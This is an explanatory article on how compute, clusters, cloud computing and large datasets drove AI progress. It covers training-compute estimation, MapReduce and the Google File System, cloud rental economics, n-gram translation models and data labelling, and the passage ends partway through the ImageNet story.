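# Cluster and Cloud Computing in AI Progress, and Whether More Compute Is Always Better

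## Compute, clusters and clouds, and what is in dispute

Compute is the amount of calculation that a computer does or has available. Artificial intelligence (AI) research depends on it, and since about 2000 researchers have gained access to vastly more. Chips became faster, engineers learned to join thousands of machines into clusters, and cloud computing let people rent machines in someone else's data centre and pay by use. Over the same period, AI programs progressed from solving toy problems to translating between languages, writing software and solving problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Researchers disagree about how much of that improvement the extra compute explains and whether adding more always helps.

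As an undergraduate in 1990, Jeffrey Dean, who later led Google's research division, was convinced that neural networks, programs made of layers of simple connected units, would solve interesting problems if they had more computing power. He wrote a thesis on training a single network with 64 processors instead of one, but 64 were far too few. In *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning*, Dean (2022) wrote that neural networks needed about a million times the power of a 1990 computer, a level that machines began to reach around 2008.

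### The basic terms

An algorithm is a set of step-by-step instructions, such as long division or a procedure for putting names in alphabetical order. A model is a program that turns an input into an output using adjustable numbers called parameters. A tiny model might predict the price of a flat as *a* times the floor area plus *b*, where *a* and *b* are its two parameters. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT are neural networks with billions of parameters.

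Developers find good values for the parameters by training the model. They repeatedly run it on a dataset, which is a collection of examples, measure its errors, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce those errors. The dataset for the flat-price model could be a list of past sales. A language model is trained on a huge body of text, which software first splits into tokens. Each token is a word or part of a word, so "unhelpful" might become "un", "help" and "ful". The model's task is to predict the next token.

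Loss measures how badly a model predicts its data, so lower is better. Language-model developers usually calculate it as the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If the text is "The capital of France is Paris", a model that gave "Paris" a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 on that token, and one that gave it 0.9 has a loss of 0.11. The model's overall loss is the average over many tokens.

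Loss measures only part of what users want from a model. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, calls it an excellent research tool in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He says it is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns from text. But loss does not account for the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which developers reward good outputs and the model gets better at science problems, coding and assisting people. Two models with equal loss can therefore differ a good deal in use.

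The usual unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on real numbers as a computer stores them, such as 3.2 × 1.5. FLOP/s is the rate per second. A modern AI chip can reach about 10^15 FLOP/s, and a person who did one sum every second would need some 32 million years to match one second of its work. Training compute is what developers spend on producing a model. Inference compute is what they or their customers spend on running the finished model, for instance when someone asks a chatbot to plan a trip. (The word has a looser use as well: Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, mostly mean by it the chips, software and data centres that make the calculation possible.)

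### One computer, many computers, rented computers

An ordinary computer has a general-purpose processor, which handles many kinds of work but does only a few things at a time. Neural network calculations, as Dean explains, consist almost entirely of multiplying and adding large tables of numbers. This work suits the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that does many simple calculations at once. Manufacturers designed GPUs to draw images, but GPUs and similar AI chips are now the main hardware for training neural networks.

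A supercomputer is a machine built to be among the fastest of its time on large calculations, and for decades such machines used special processors and were very expensive. A cluster is many computers joined by a network and used together on one job, and the computers can be ordinary ones. In 1994 Thomas Sterling and Donald Becker at NASA built a well-known early example, Beowulf, from 16 desktop PCs. Clusters were attractive because mass-produced machines are cheap for the amount of calculation they do. The drawback is that the machines must pass intermediate results to one another, and processors sit idle while they wait for data.

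The two categories now overlap. Google links its own AI chips through fast custom networks into what Dean calls supercomputers, which are also clusters. These clusters share little with a cluster of 16 desktop PCs beyond the basic principle of clustering, because their chips and networks are specialised and expensive.

A cloud is an arrangement for using machines, however they are built. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), the standard definition from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists five characteristics. Customers can obtain machines on demand without dealing with the provider's staff, reach them over a network, and quickly take more or fewer as needed. The provider pools its equipment among many customers and meters their use, typically for billing. A research group can thus rent a hundred machines for an afternoon. If those machines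 work together on one job, they form a cluster, but a company that owns its cluster needs no cloud provider. The NIST definition also includes private clouds that serve a single organisation, though in ordinary speech the cloud means rented computers.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

Developers often do not publish how much compute they used, so outsiders estimate it. There are two common methods. Some legal duties under the European Union's AI Act depend on the amount of compute, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept either method.

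One method counts the operations that the model requires:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the number of FLOP per parameter needed to train on one token. In the forward pass, which produces a prediction, each parameter multiplies an incoming number and the network adds the product to a running total, which makes 2 FLOP per parameter. The backward pass works out how to change the parameters. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains that this requires two calculations for each layer, one for the layer's own parameters and one to carry the error back to the previous layer. Each takes about as much computation as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds 4 FLOP, for a total of 6. The European Commission gives the example of a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which works out at 7.5 × 10^22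 FLOP.

Tokens count each time a model trains on them. Another model on the Commission's list went through a dataset of 61 billion tokens 164 times, so the figure to enter is about 10 trillion. For some designs, the correction lowers the estimate. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters, the "experts" chosen for each token, to make a prediction, and Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the research group's database of models, counts only these active parameters.

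The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical top speed that the developer achieves. Epoch AI puts it at around 30–50% for large training runs. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, and few jobs divide neatly enough to keep every part of every chip busy.

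Take 10,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s each, running at 40% utilisation for 100 days. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

One such chip working alone at the same utilisation would need a million days, or more than 2,700 years. By the formula based on operations, the run could train, for example, a model with 400 billion parameters on 14.4 trillion tokens. European law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP is general-purpose AI, and that one trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries systemic risk, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The example run would pass the higher threshold on its 29th day.

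The Commission asks developers, who know their own hardware, for compute figures accurate to within 30%. Outsiders' estimates are less accurate. In Epoch AI's database, even a "confident" entry may be wrong by a factor of three either way, and a "speculative" one by a factor of about 31. The entry for OpenAI's GPT-4, which rests on second-hand reports, is speculative. Comparisons between models whose compute differs a thousandfold still hold despite errors of that size, but the errors are often too large to support a claim that one leading model used twice the compute of another.

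The operation count also gives a rough figure for inference. Running a finished model requires only the forward pass, so each token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter. A 1,000-token answer from the 400-billion-parameter model takes about 8 × 10^14 FLOP, less than a second of one chip's peak output. If the model first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, the total is about fifty times higher. Training the model takes as much compute as about 43 billion of the short answers, a number that a service with a billion users would reach after 43 answers each.

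### Compute and data, or better methods?

OpenAI estimated that training compute was doubling every 3.4 months. Epoch AI's later *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* used about ten times as much data and put the doubling time at about six months, which is still fourfold growth a year. For the leading models since 2018, Epoch AI found growth of four to five times a year and attributed it to larger clusters, faster chips and longer training runs, the quantities in the hardware formula.

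Methods also improved during those years, which raises the question of how much of the progress came from more compute and data and how much from better algorithms. Compute and data belong together here because training a given model on twice as many tokens takes twice the FLOP. Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson", the best-known statement of the case for compute, argues that general methods able to use growing compute have repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge.

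The contributions of compute and algorithms are hard to separate, partly because some algorithms give substantial gains only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with made-up numbers. A mixture-of-experts design might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient in a run of 10^25. A laboratory with a small cluster would then get almost no benefit from an invention that greatly helps a laboratory with a big one, and it is not obvious whether to credit the difference to the invention or to the cluster.

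The way compute is counted adds to the difficulty. Developers use compute for experiments as well as for the final training run, and the European Commission lets them exclude exploratory research that leads to more efficient training techniques from the training figure. That makes sense for a regulator who wants to know how large a model's training run was, but the figure then omits compute used to discover a better algorithm, so the benefit seems to come from ideas alone.

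Compute is also useful after training. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains have come increasingly from refining models after pretraining and from letting them reason for longer, although larger pretraining runs still help. Anyone who compares models by training compute alone would credit better methods with some gains that came from using more compute on each answer.

### What "not always better" can mean

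Whether more compute is always better is a separate question. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has said that a faster machine with a poor algorithm merely reaches the wrong answer sooner. People who say that more compute is not always better may be making any of four different complaints, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

The extra compute may achieve nothing. Bengio and colleagues note that reasoning systems sometimes produce irrelevant or repetitive chains of thought, and a model that repeats itself for another 10,000 tokens uses compute without getting closer to an answer. However, Dean's thesis is a reason not to conclude too much from such failures, because a 64-fold increase in compute did not make neural networks useful on hard problems, but a millionfold increase did.

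More compute may also improve a system too little to justify the price, and that depends on who is paying. A slight fall in a model's error rate may be worth millions of dollars to a company that serves a billion people and nothing to a hospital that needs the system for one routine task. Developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch already costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues, so it matters what else the money could be used for.

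A stronger complaint is that more compute can make the result worse. If developers train a large model for too long on a small dataset, the model fits the quirks of those examples and predicts new ones less accurately than if training had stopped earlier.

Finally, a user can get exactly what they want from compute and leave other people worse off. A fraudster who can run a model more often can send more convincing scams to more people. Legitimate work can also cause harm as a side effect. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed close to the 10^15 FLOP/s in the worked example. By the power formula that Epoch AI uses, 10,000 H100s draw about 14 megawatts at full load, including cooling, or as much as 33 gigawatt-hours over 100 days. The developer pays for the electricity, but if the demand raises prices or pollution nearby, the neighbours are worse off whether or not they use the model.

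## How clusters and rented computers made large-scale computation available

Web search companies, above all Google, worked out how to make thousands of cheap computers work as one. Barroso, Dean and Hölzle explained in *Web Search for a Planet* (2003) that a single Google search read hundreds of megabytes of data and took tens of billions of processor cycles, and that thousands of searches arrived every second at busy times. Handling them required about as much equipment as the largest supercomputer sites had. Google used more than 15,000 machines that resembled mid-range desktop PCs.

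### Why cheap machines won

Clusters made large-scale computation available mainly because they were cheaper. In late 2002, a rack of 88 small servers with 176 processors cost about $278,000, or roughly $1,600 per processor. A typical high-end server with eight processors of the same speed cost about $758,000, or roughly $95,000 per processor. Buyers of the high-end server were paying largely for fast connections between its processors and for parts that seldom failed.

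Google's engineers split their index of the web into pieces and gave each piece to a group of identical machines. A search went to one machine in every group, each machine looked through its piece, and the system merged the results. Machines with different pieces did not need to exchange data, so doubling the number of machines nearly doubled the capacity. When a machine failed, the system sent its searches to another machine in the same group.

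Barroso and colleagues recommended this design only for some programs. They thought large shared-memory machines could be worth their price when processors must exchange a lot of data relative to how much they calculate. Training a large neural network is such a job, which is why modern AI clusters have expensive networks.

### Storing data on machines that fail

If a computer breaks down once every three years on average, a cluster of 10,000 will have about nine breakdowns a day. *The Google File System* (Ghemawat, Gobioff and Leung, 2003) described storage software designed on the assumption that such failures are normal.

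The software cuts each file into 64-megabyte chunks and by default stores three copies of every chunk, on machines in different racks. One machine, the master, keeps a list of the chunks in each file and the location of every copy. A one-terabyte file has about 15,000 chunks. The master needs less than 64 bytes of memory to track each one, so about a megabyte is enough for the whole file.

To read part of a file, a program first works out which chunk it needs and sends a request to the master. The master sends back a list of the machines that hold copies, and the program fetches the data directly from one of them, usually the closest. Because the data never passes through the master, a single master can serve hundreds of machines.

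The master also exchanges regular messages with the storage machines. If one stops responding, the master has other machines make new copies of the chunks it held. Disks can corrupt data without visibly failing, so each storage machine keeps a checksum, a short number calculated from the data, for every 64 kilobytes. If the data no longer matches its checksum, the program reads another copy and the master replaces the bad one.

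Ghemawat and colleagues tested the recovery by shutting down a storage machine that held 600 gigabytes. The cluster restored all the missing copies in 23.2 minutes. The surviving copies were spread over many machines, so up to 91 transfers could run at once. Running one transfer at a time at the permitted speed would have taken more than a day. The drawback was the extra disk space. One of Google's clusters used 155 terabytes of disk to hold 52 terabytes of files.

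### Counting words with MapReduce

Google's programmers had written hundreds of separate programs to analyse web pages and records of searches, and each program needed its own code for dividing the work among machines, moving data and handling failures. In *MapReduce*, Dean and Ghemawat (2004) put that code into a shared library, so programmers only had to write two functions, called map and reduce.

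Suppose a programmer wants to count how often each word occurs in a collection of documents. A real collection might fill thousands of disks, but two short documents, "the dog saw the cat" and "the cat ran", are enough to show the method.

1. The library splits the input into pieces, usually of 16 to 64 megabytes. In this example each document is one piece. A coordinating program, again called the master, assigns each piece to a free machine. It prefers a machine that already has the data on its disk, because the network is slow compared with the disks.
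2. Each machine runs the map function on its piece. For a word count, the function outputs every word together with the number 1. The first document gives (the, 1), (dog, 1), (saw, 1), (the, 1), (cat, 1), and the second gives (the, 1), (cat, 1), (ran, 1). The machines save these pairs on their own disks.
3. In the shuffle, all the pairs for a given word go to the same machine. The library uses a fixed formula that turns each word into the number of a reduce task, so "the" has the same destination whichever document it came from. The receiving machine sorts its pairs to bring identical words together.
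4. The reduce function adds up the numbers for each word: "the" 3, "cat" 2, and 1 each for "dog", "saw" and "ran". Each reduce task writes its totals to a file.

The shuffle can put a heavy load on the network, since a common word may occur millions of times. Programmers can reduce the load with an optional function that adds up the counts on each map machine before the shuffle. The first machine then sends (the, 2) instead of two pairs.

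Dean and Ghemawat often divided a job into 200,000 map tasks and 5,000 reduce tasks for 2,000 machines. With so many small tasks, a fast machine can do more of them, and if a machine fails, many others can share its work.

The master contacts every machine periodically and reassigns the tasks of any that do not reply. Other machines must repeat even the map tasks that the failed machine had finished, because the results were on its disk. Finished reduce tasks do not need repeating, since their output is in the Google File System. Repeating a task does not change the result as long as the map and reduce functions always give the same output for the same input, as the vast majority at Google did.

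A slow machine can cause more trouble than a failed one, because the whole job has to wait for it. A faulty disk, for example, might read one megabyte a second instead of 30. To shorten the wait, the master starts a second copy of every unfinished task when a job is nearly done, and uses whichever copy finishes first.

Dean and Ghemawat measured both safeguards by sorting a terabyte of data on about 1,700 machines, which normally took 891 seconds. When they stopped 200 of the worker processes, the job took only 5% longer. When they switched off the second copies, it took 44% longer, and the last five tasks alone delayed it by about 300 seconds. Losing 200 actual machines would have slowed the job more than the first test did, because in that test the machines still worked and the cluster restarted the processes immediately.

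The library saved programmers a lot of work. The sorting program needed fewer than 50 lines of user code, and one phase of the program that built Google's search index shrank from about 3,800 lines to 700. People who had never programmed a cluster could write a simple program and run it on a thousand machines within half an hour. By September 2004, Google's programmers had written almost 900 MapReduce programs, including some for large-scale machine learning. The jobs that Dean and Ghemawat counted for August 2004 used 79,186 machine-days, or about 217 years on a single computer.

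### Hadoop takes the method outside Google

Google published its designs but not the software. Programmers elsewhere wrote Hadoop, a free, open-source version of MapReduce. According to The Paper Trail's *The Google File System* (2008), Hadoop's file system closely follows Google's. Yahoo and Facebook ran Hadoop on large clusters, and much smaller organisations could try it on whatever computers they had.

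An engineer at the music-streaming company Spotify recalls one such attempt in *A brief history of Hadoop at Spotify* (2014). The company stacked some machines on a pallet in the room with the football table. A machine-learning job kept failing halfway because the computer at the top of the pile crashed. The engineer eventually noticed the sun shining on it through the window and nailed up a blanket, and the job finished. In the summer of 2009 Spotify installed its first proper cluster, with 30 machines.

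### Renting a thousand computers for an hour

Hadoop was free, but its users still had to pay for a cluster to run it on. Cloud companies removed most of the initial expense by renting out virtual machines. A virtual machine is software that behaves like a separate computer, with its own operating system and files. One physical computer can run several of them for different customers while keeping the machines isolated from one another. The provider can create or delete a virtual machine in minutes, whereas a new physical server can take weeks to buy and install.

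In *A View of Cloud Computing* (2010), researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out that using 1,000 servers for one hour cost no more than using one server for 1,000 hours. At Amazon's basic price of $0.10 per server-hour at the time, either option cost $100. With 1,000 servers, the customer would have the result in an hour instead of nearly six weeks.

Someone who buys 1,000 servers cannot get that bargain, because they still own the servers when the hour is over. A cloud provider can rent its servers to the next customer. The Berkeley researchers cited estimates that servers in ordinary data centres worked at only 5% to 20% of capacity on average, because owners bought enough for their busiest moments. Electricity, networks, equipment and operations also cost five to seven times less in very large data centres than in medium-sized ones.

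Suppose a research group in 2010 wants to analyse 10 terabytes of web pages, a job that takes 10,000 server-hours. At $0.10 per server-hour, the rent is $1,000 whether the group uses one server for about 417 days or 500 servers for 20 hours. Buying 500 comparable servers at $2,000 each would cost $1 million. Each would have to run for 20,000 hours, or more than two years without a break, before buying it became cheaper than renting, even ignoring electricity and repairs.

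The example leaves out the cost of getting the data to the cloud. At the Berkeley researchers' figure of $100 to $150 per terabyte, the transfer would cost more than the calculation. It would also take over 45 days at 20 megabits per second, compared with 20 hours for the analysis. The researchers suggested sending the disks by overnight courier instead.

The job must also divide well. If 1% of the work, or 100 hours, has to run in sequence on a single machine, the whole job takes about 120 hours instead of 20. A group that kept all 500 servers for all 120 hours would pay about $6,000. Some scientific programs also need all their parts to run at the same moment, because each part uses results from the others. Programmers had no way to ensure this on the clouds of 2010.

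The provider must also have enough free machines. Shortages were rare when each customer was small compared with the cloud. The video company Animoto, for example, went from 50 servers to 3,500 in three days when its service became popular on Facebook.

### Renting for large training runs

For a large training run, moving the data is the easiest condition to meet. At about four bytes per token, the 14.4 trillion tokens in the earlier example take up less than 60 terabytes. Even at 2010 prices, transferring them would cost under $10,000, which is very little for a run that uses 10,000 chips for 100 days.

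Dividing the work is harder because the chips must exchange results throughout training. The developer needs them all at the same time, with fast connections between them, so ten thousand spare chips scattered around the world would be a poor substitute.

Spare capacity is the condition that most clearly isn't met. A provider would lose a lot of money by keeping 100,000 AI chips idle in case someone wanted them next month, so developers often reserve chips on long contracts, and some take over entire sites. A June 2026 dataset from Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the only user of Amazon's data centre in New Carlisle and OpenAI as the only user of Oracle's in Abilene. Meta uses its own data centres.

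Amazon already offered long-term reservations at lower rates in 2010. The Berkeley researchers distinguished these from true pay-by-use, in which the customer pays nothing for idle time. A developer who reserves a cluster pays for idle time, much as an owner does, and therefore has good reason to run experiments or serve customers' requests between training runs.

Part of the Berkeley argument still holds. A developer with enough reserved chips can use 10,000 chips for 100 days or 20,000 for 50 days, and the number of chip-days is the same if the training divides equally well. A university group that needs eight GPUs for a weekend can still rent them by the hour. However, cloud providers no longer offer enough machines at short notice for the largest jobs.

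### When one machine is enough

Once clusters were easy to get, people also used them for jobs that did not need them. In *Nobody ever got fired for buying a cluster*, Appuswamy, Gkantsidis and colleagues (2013) looked at 174,000 jobs that ran on a Microsoft cluster in one month of 2011. The median job had less than 14 gigabytes of input, which would fit in the memory of a single good server. The researchers estimated a similar median for Yahoo, and at Facebook at least 90% of jobs had under 100 gigabytes of input.

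The researchers, who worked at Microsoft, then ran 11 Hadoop jobs on one large server and on clusters of eight and 16 workstations. The server cost about $25,000, the smaller cluster $19,000 and the larger one $38,000. The server was faster than the eight-machine cluster on nine jobs and came within 5% on the other two. The 16-machine cluster was faster than the server on six of the 11, but the server did more work per watt on every job.

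The server's advantage came mainly from the shuffle. In a 10-gigabyte sort, the shuffle took 67 seconds on the eight-machine cluster, where the data had to cross a network, and 4 seconds inside the server. Jobs that mostly involved calculation suited the clusters better. According to the study's introduction, the server gave better performance per dollar than the 16-machine cluster on every job, but the detailed results describe the server as slightly worse on jobs dominated by the map step.

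The server also needed careful tuning. Standard Hadoop ran inefficiently on a single machine, and the researchers' changes made one job run four times as fast and another seven times as fast. Without those changes, an ordinary user in 2013 might well have found the cluster faster. The speedups support a narrower version of the researchers' point, that better software can sometimes replace extra machines.

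The server did not have enough memory to sort much more than 100 gigabytes, and at that size the 16-machine cluster offered nearly the same value for money. Counting jobs also understates the importance of large ones. A fifth of the jobs on Microsoft's cluster had at least a terabyte of input, more than seventy times the median, so they probably accounted for much of its work.

Appuswamy and colleagues were right that a cluster is often a waste for a small job, including some machine learning jobs. One of their tests grouped music tags from just 72 megabytes of data. But the training run in the earlier example is too large for one server, even with tuning.

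### The scale in 2026

The supply of AI chips is still growing quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, compared with about sixfold growth in 2023. These figures cover only newly sold chips, and the total number in use grows at a different rate.

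Training compute has grown faster. Epoch AI estimates that for frontier language models, the most capable of their time, it has risen fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in all. If both trends continued, the largest training runs' share of newly sold computing power would double every year. That cannot go on indefinitely, so either chip sales must grow faster or training runs must grow more slowly.

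SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, is the largest known AI data centre. Epoch AI puts its capacity at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, meaning its chips have the combined peak speed of 1.5 million Nvidia H100s. In September 2024 the largest known centre had about 100,000. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, China, has 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Meta's Hyperion site should reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028.

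In its June analysis, Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. The estimate is based on only ten data points, and when the researchers varied these to allow for measurement errors, the growth rate ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year, with a central estimate of 3.3. The record for electrical power has doubled more slowly, every ten months, because newer chips do more calculation per watt.

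At the same 40% utilisation, Colossus 2 could in principle complete the 100-day training run in the earlier example in about 16 hours. This assumes the whole site can work on one model, but a developer may divide a data centre among several training runs, experiments and customers.

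## How large datasets were gathered and what they changed

By 2000 the web contained hundreds of billions of words, but most language researchers still trained and compared their programs on a million words or fewer. Banko and Brill, two researchers at Microsoft, wanted to improve a grammar checker, and before developing a better algorithm they tried training existing ones on much more text. *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001) describes their tests on telling apart words that people often confuse, such as "then" and "than" or "weather" and "whether".

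### A billion words for a grammar checker

Banko and Brill replaced each word that is easily confused with another with a marker, and a program had to work out the missing word from the words around it. Well-edited text already contains the right answers, so nobody had to label the training examples. Banko and Brill collected a billion words of news, scientific abstracts, government transcripts and literature, about a thousand times as much as anyone had used for this problem. They tested the programs on a million words from the *Wall Street Journal*, which they had kept out of the training text.

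Accuracy kept rising up to a billion words, and each tenfold increase in text brought a roughly equal improvement. This is easy to miss on a small dataset. In a companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, the two researchers plotted accuracy up to one million words, and the curve seemed to be levelling off. But if every doubling helps equally, going from 500,000 words to a million helps only as much as going from 100,000 to 200,000, so the curve seems to flatten wherever the data ends.

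The ranking of the programs also changed with the amount of training text, so results on a million words were a poor guide to which program to choose for a billion. The simplest program filled a gap with the word that had appeared most often between the same two neighbours, such as "know" and "he" in "know ___ he". If it had no record of that pair, it used only the word before the gap, then only the word after, and finally the most common word overall. With a million words of training text, this program was among the best. With 10 million, it beat every other program trained on one million. With a billion, it was the worst of all, probably because two neighbouring words give only limited information about the missing one.

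Even training on a billion words left errors that more text could not fix. The researchers examined a sample of mistakes by one of the more sophisticated programs. In 57% of them, a helpful word was present but had never appeared in training, so more text might have helped. In another 42%, the clues that the program used were not enough to determine the answer, as in "It's like you're king of the hill". Those cases needed a program that could use more of the sentence or its meaning.

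The extra text also needed correct labels. Banko and Brill trained ten copies of a program on different samples of a million correctly labelled words, let them label more text, and kept the examples on which all ten agreed. Accuracy at choosing between "then" and "than" rose from 96.2% to 97.2% when they added labels from 100 million words, but fell to 95.9% with 500 million. When they also kept doubtful labels, accuracy at 500 million words was only 76%. Training on a billion correctly labelled words gave 98.8%.

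### Machine translation moves to Google

In the early 2000s Franz Och worked on machine translation at the University of Southern California. Earlier translation programs had relied on dictionaries and grammar rules written by hand, whereas Och's program learned from examples of translated text. It did very well in annual contests run by DARPA, a US military research agency. But his group had only a few machines, and Och recalls in Xconomy's *Inside Google's Age of Augmented Humanity* that translating a single test sentence could take a few days. Google hired him in early 2004, which gave him access to its data centres and to the translated texts it had found on the web.

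To translate an Arabic sentence, a program of this kind searches for the English sentence with the highest value of

P(English sentence) × P(Arabic sentence | English sentence).

The right-hand factor is the probability of the Arabic sentence given the English one. It comes from a translation model, which learns from texts that exist in both languages, such as United Nations proceedings. The left-hand factor comes from a language model, which learns how likely a string of words is in English. If "strong tea" and "powerful tea" get the same score from the translation model, "strong tea" will get a higher score from the language model because English writers use it far more often. The language model needs only English text, which is much more plentiful than translated text, so it was easier to enlarge.

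Och presented his first results from Google at a workshop in 2005. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) describes the talk from a co-author's memory. Och showed a bar chart on which accuracy rose each time he doubled the training text. The final system used well over a trillion words and more than a thousand processor cores. It beat the best existing results by a margin the audience had thought impossible, and doctoral students wondered whether their unfinished dissertations still mattered.

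Two years later, *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (2007) gave the full account of how Brants, Popat and colleagues at Google, including Och and Dean, had trained language models on up to 2 trillion tokens.

### N-grams and Stupid Backoff

These language models consisted of counts. An n-gram is a sequence of n tokens, so "strong tea" is a 2-gram and "a cup of tea" is a 4-gram. To estimate the probability of a word given the words before it, the model divides the number of times the whole sequence occurred by the number of times the words before it occurred. If "a cup of" appears 10,000 times in the training text and "a cup of tea" appears 2,000 times, the probability of "tea" after "a cup of" is 0.2.

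The difficulty is that most long sequences never occur, even in a huge collection, and a perfectly good sentence would get a probability of zero. The Google team's solution, which they named Stupid Backoff, drops the earliest word and tries again with a shorter sequence, multiplying the result by 0.4 as a penalty. For a 3-gram model, where *w* follows the words *u v*:

- score(*w* | *u v*) = count(*u v w*) / count(*u v*), if *u v w* occurs in the training text
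- score(*w* | *u v*) = 0.4 × score(*w* | *v*), if it does not

In *N-gram Language Models*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) ask what might follow "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully". "Blue" is a likely answer, and "refrigerator" is not. Suppose that neither "so beautifully blue" nor "so beautifully refrigerator" occurs in the training text, but that "beautifully" occurs 50,000 times and is followed by "blue" 100 times. The score for "blue" is then 0.4 × 100/50,000, or 0.0008. "Beautifully refrigerator" doesn't occur either, so the program backs off twice and uses the overall frequency of "refrigerator". If that is five words in a million, the score is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.000005, or 0.0000008, a thousandth of the score for "blue".

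The established method, Kneser-Ney smoothing, takes a little away from the count of every sequence in the training data and shares it among unseen sequences, by an amount that depends on the context. When it falls back on shorter sequences, it uses the number of different words that come before a word instead of how often the word occurs. "Francisco" is a common word but almost always follows "San", so Kneser-Ney gives it a low probability after anything else.

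All this takes several rounds of calculation and moves a lot of data between machines. Stupid Backoff needs only the raw counts, which MapReduce can produce in much the same way as the word count described earlier. In a patent application, Brants and colleagues proposed sending all sequences with the same first two words to the same machine, which could then do the divisions without data from any other machine. The scores for all possible next words do not add up to 1, so they are not true probabilities, but the translation program only has to compare candidates.

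As the training text grew, Stupid Backoff came close to Kneser-Ney in quality. That makes sense, because more text leaves fewer unseen sequences, so the way the program handles them matters less.

Translation quality also kept improving. Brants and Xu (2009), in *Distributed Language Models*, reported a nearly constant gain with each doubling of the training text, even at 2 trillion tokens. This was good news for Google, but at that rate ten equal gains require about a thousand times as much text, and twenty require about a million times as much.

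### A university group catches up

For years after Google Translate launched, large commercial systems led the annual rankings for translation into English. Then in 2013 an academic group won convincingly with modest hardware. Saphra and colleagues give much of the credit to KenLM, a free program for building and using n-gram models.

Older programs kept every sequence in memory, so the size of the memory limited the size of the model. Heafield, Pouzyrevsky and colleagues, in *Scalable Modified Kneser-Ney Language Model Estimation* (2013), explained how KenLM instead writes the sequences to disk, sorts them, and reads them back in order. To calculate how often each word follows "the cat", for example, it needs every sequence that begins with "the cat", and sorting puts these next to one another. The program can therefore work through a huge collection while holding only a small part of it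 in memory.

KenLM built a full Kneser-Ney model from 126 billion tokens in 2.8 days on one machine with 140 gigabytes of memory. In 2007, Google had used 400 machines for two days to build a Kneser-Ney model from 31 billion words, over a thousand times as many machine-days per word. Part of the difference came from six years of hardware improvements, and part came from more efficient software. Google's series of MapReduce jobs copied the data over the network three times at each step, when one copy would have been enough.

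The team added the large model to the University of Edinburgh's translation system, which had used 7 billion tokens of English. The extra text, 18 times as much as the system had used before, raised its BLEU score by 0.8 points for each of Czech, French and Spanish. BLEU is an automatic measure, from 0 to 100, of how closely a translation matches the wording of a human one. The baseline scores were between 27 and 33, so the gain was useful but small.

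The hardware was modest only compared with Google's. The compressed model took up 643 gigabytes, and the researchers needed a machine with a terabyte of memory to translate with it. They also had time on publicly funded supercomputers. Still, a university could now use the better method on a large dataset, which removed much of the reason for using Stupid Backoff.

### Neural networks replace the counts

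Within a few years, neural networks had replaced n-gram translation systems. An n-gram model stores "the cat slept" and "the dog slept" as unrelated entries, so sentences about cats don't improve its predictions about dogs. A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers, which it adjusts during training. Words used in similar ways end up with similar numbers, so training on sentences about cats also helps it predict sentences about dogs.

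*Language Modeling in the Era of Abundant Data* (Chelba, 2017) compares methods on a standard benchmark where they all train on the same text of about a billion words. The Kneser-Ney model had a perplexity of 67.6 (a loss of 4.21), and a neural network had 51.3 (a loss of 3.94). Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. The neural network's advantage could not have come from extra text, though it did need much more calculation per word than looking up a count. A counting method that also used word sequences with gaps did almost as well as the neural network, with a perplexity of 52.9.

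N-grams are still useful as a supplement. *The COUNT* (2026) combines Stupid Backoff with large language models, because counting sequences takes a fraction of the compute needed to train a large model on the same text.

### Paying people to label photographs

Writers and translators had produced the data for these language systems in their ordinary work, but for many other tasks, people have to label the examples. Banko and Brill estimated that checking the part of speech of every word in a billion-word collection would take people 1.5 million hours and cost $15 million at $10 an hour. They thought better tools might greatly reduce this, for instance by showing people only the words a program had probably mislabeled.

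The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues faced a similar problem when they began building ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, in 2007. They took their categories from WordNet, a database that organises English words by meaning, and used image search engines to find candidate photographs for each category. Many of the results were wrong, so the team used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people small amounts to do short tasks, to sort them. Each worker saw the definition of a category with a page of candidates and clicked on the photographs that matched.

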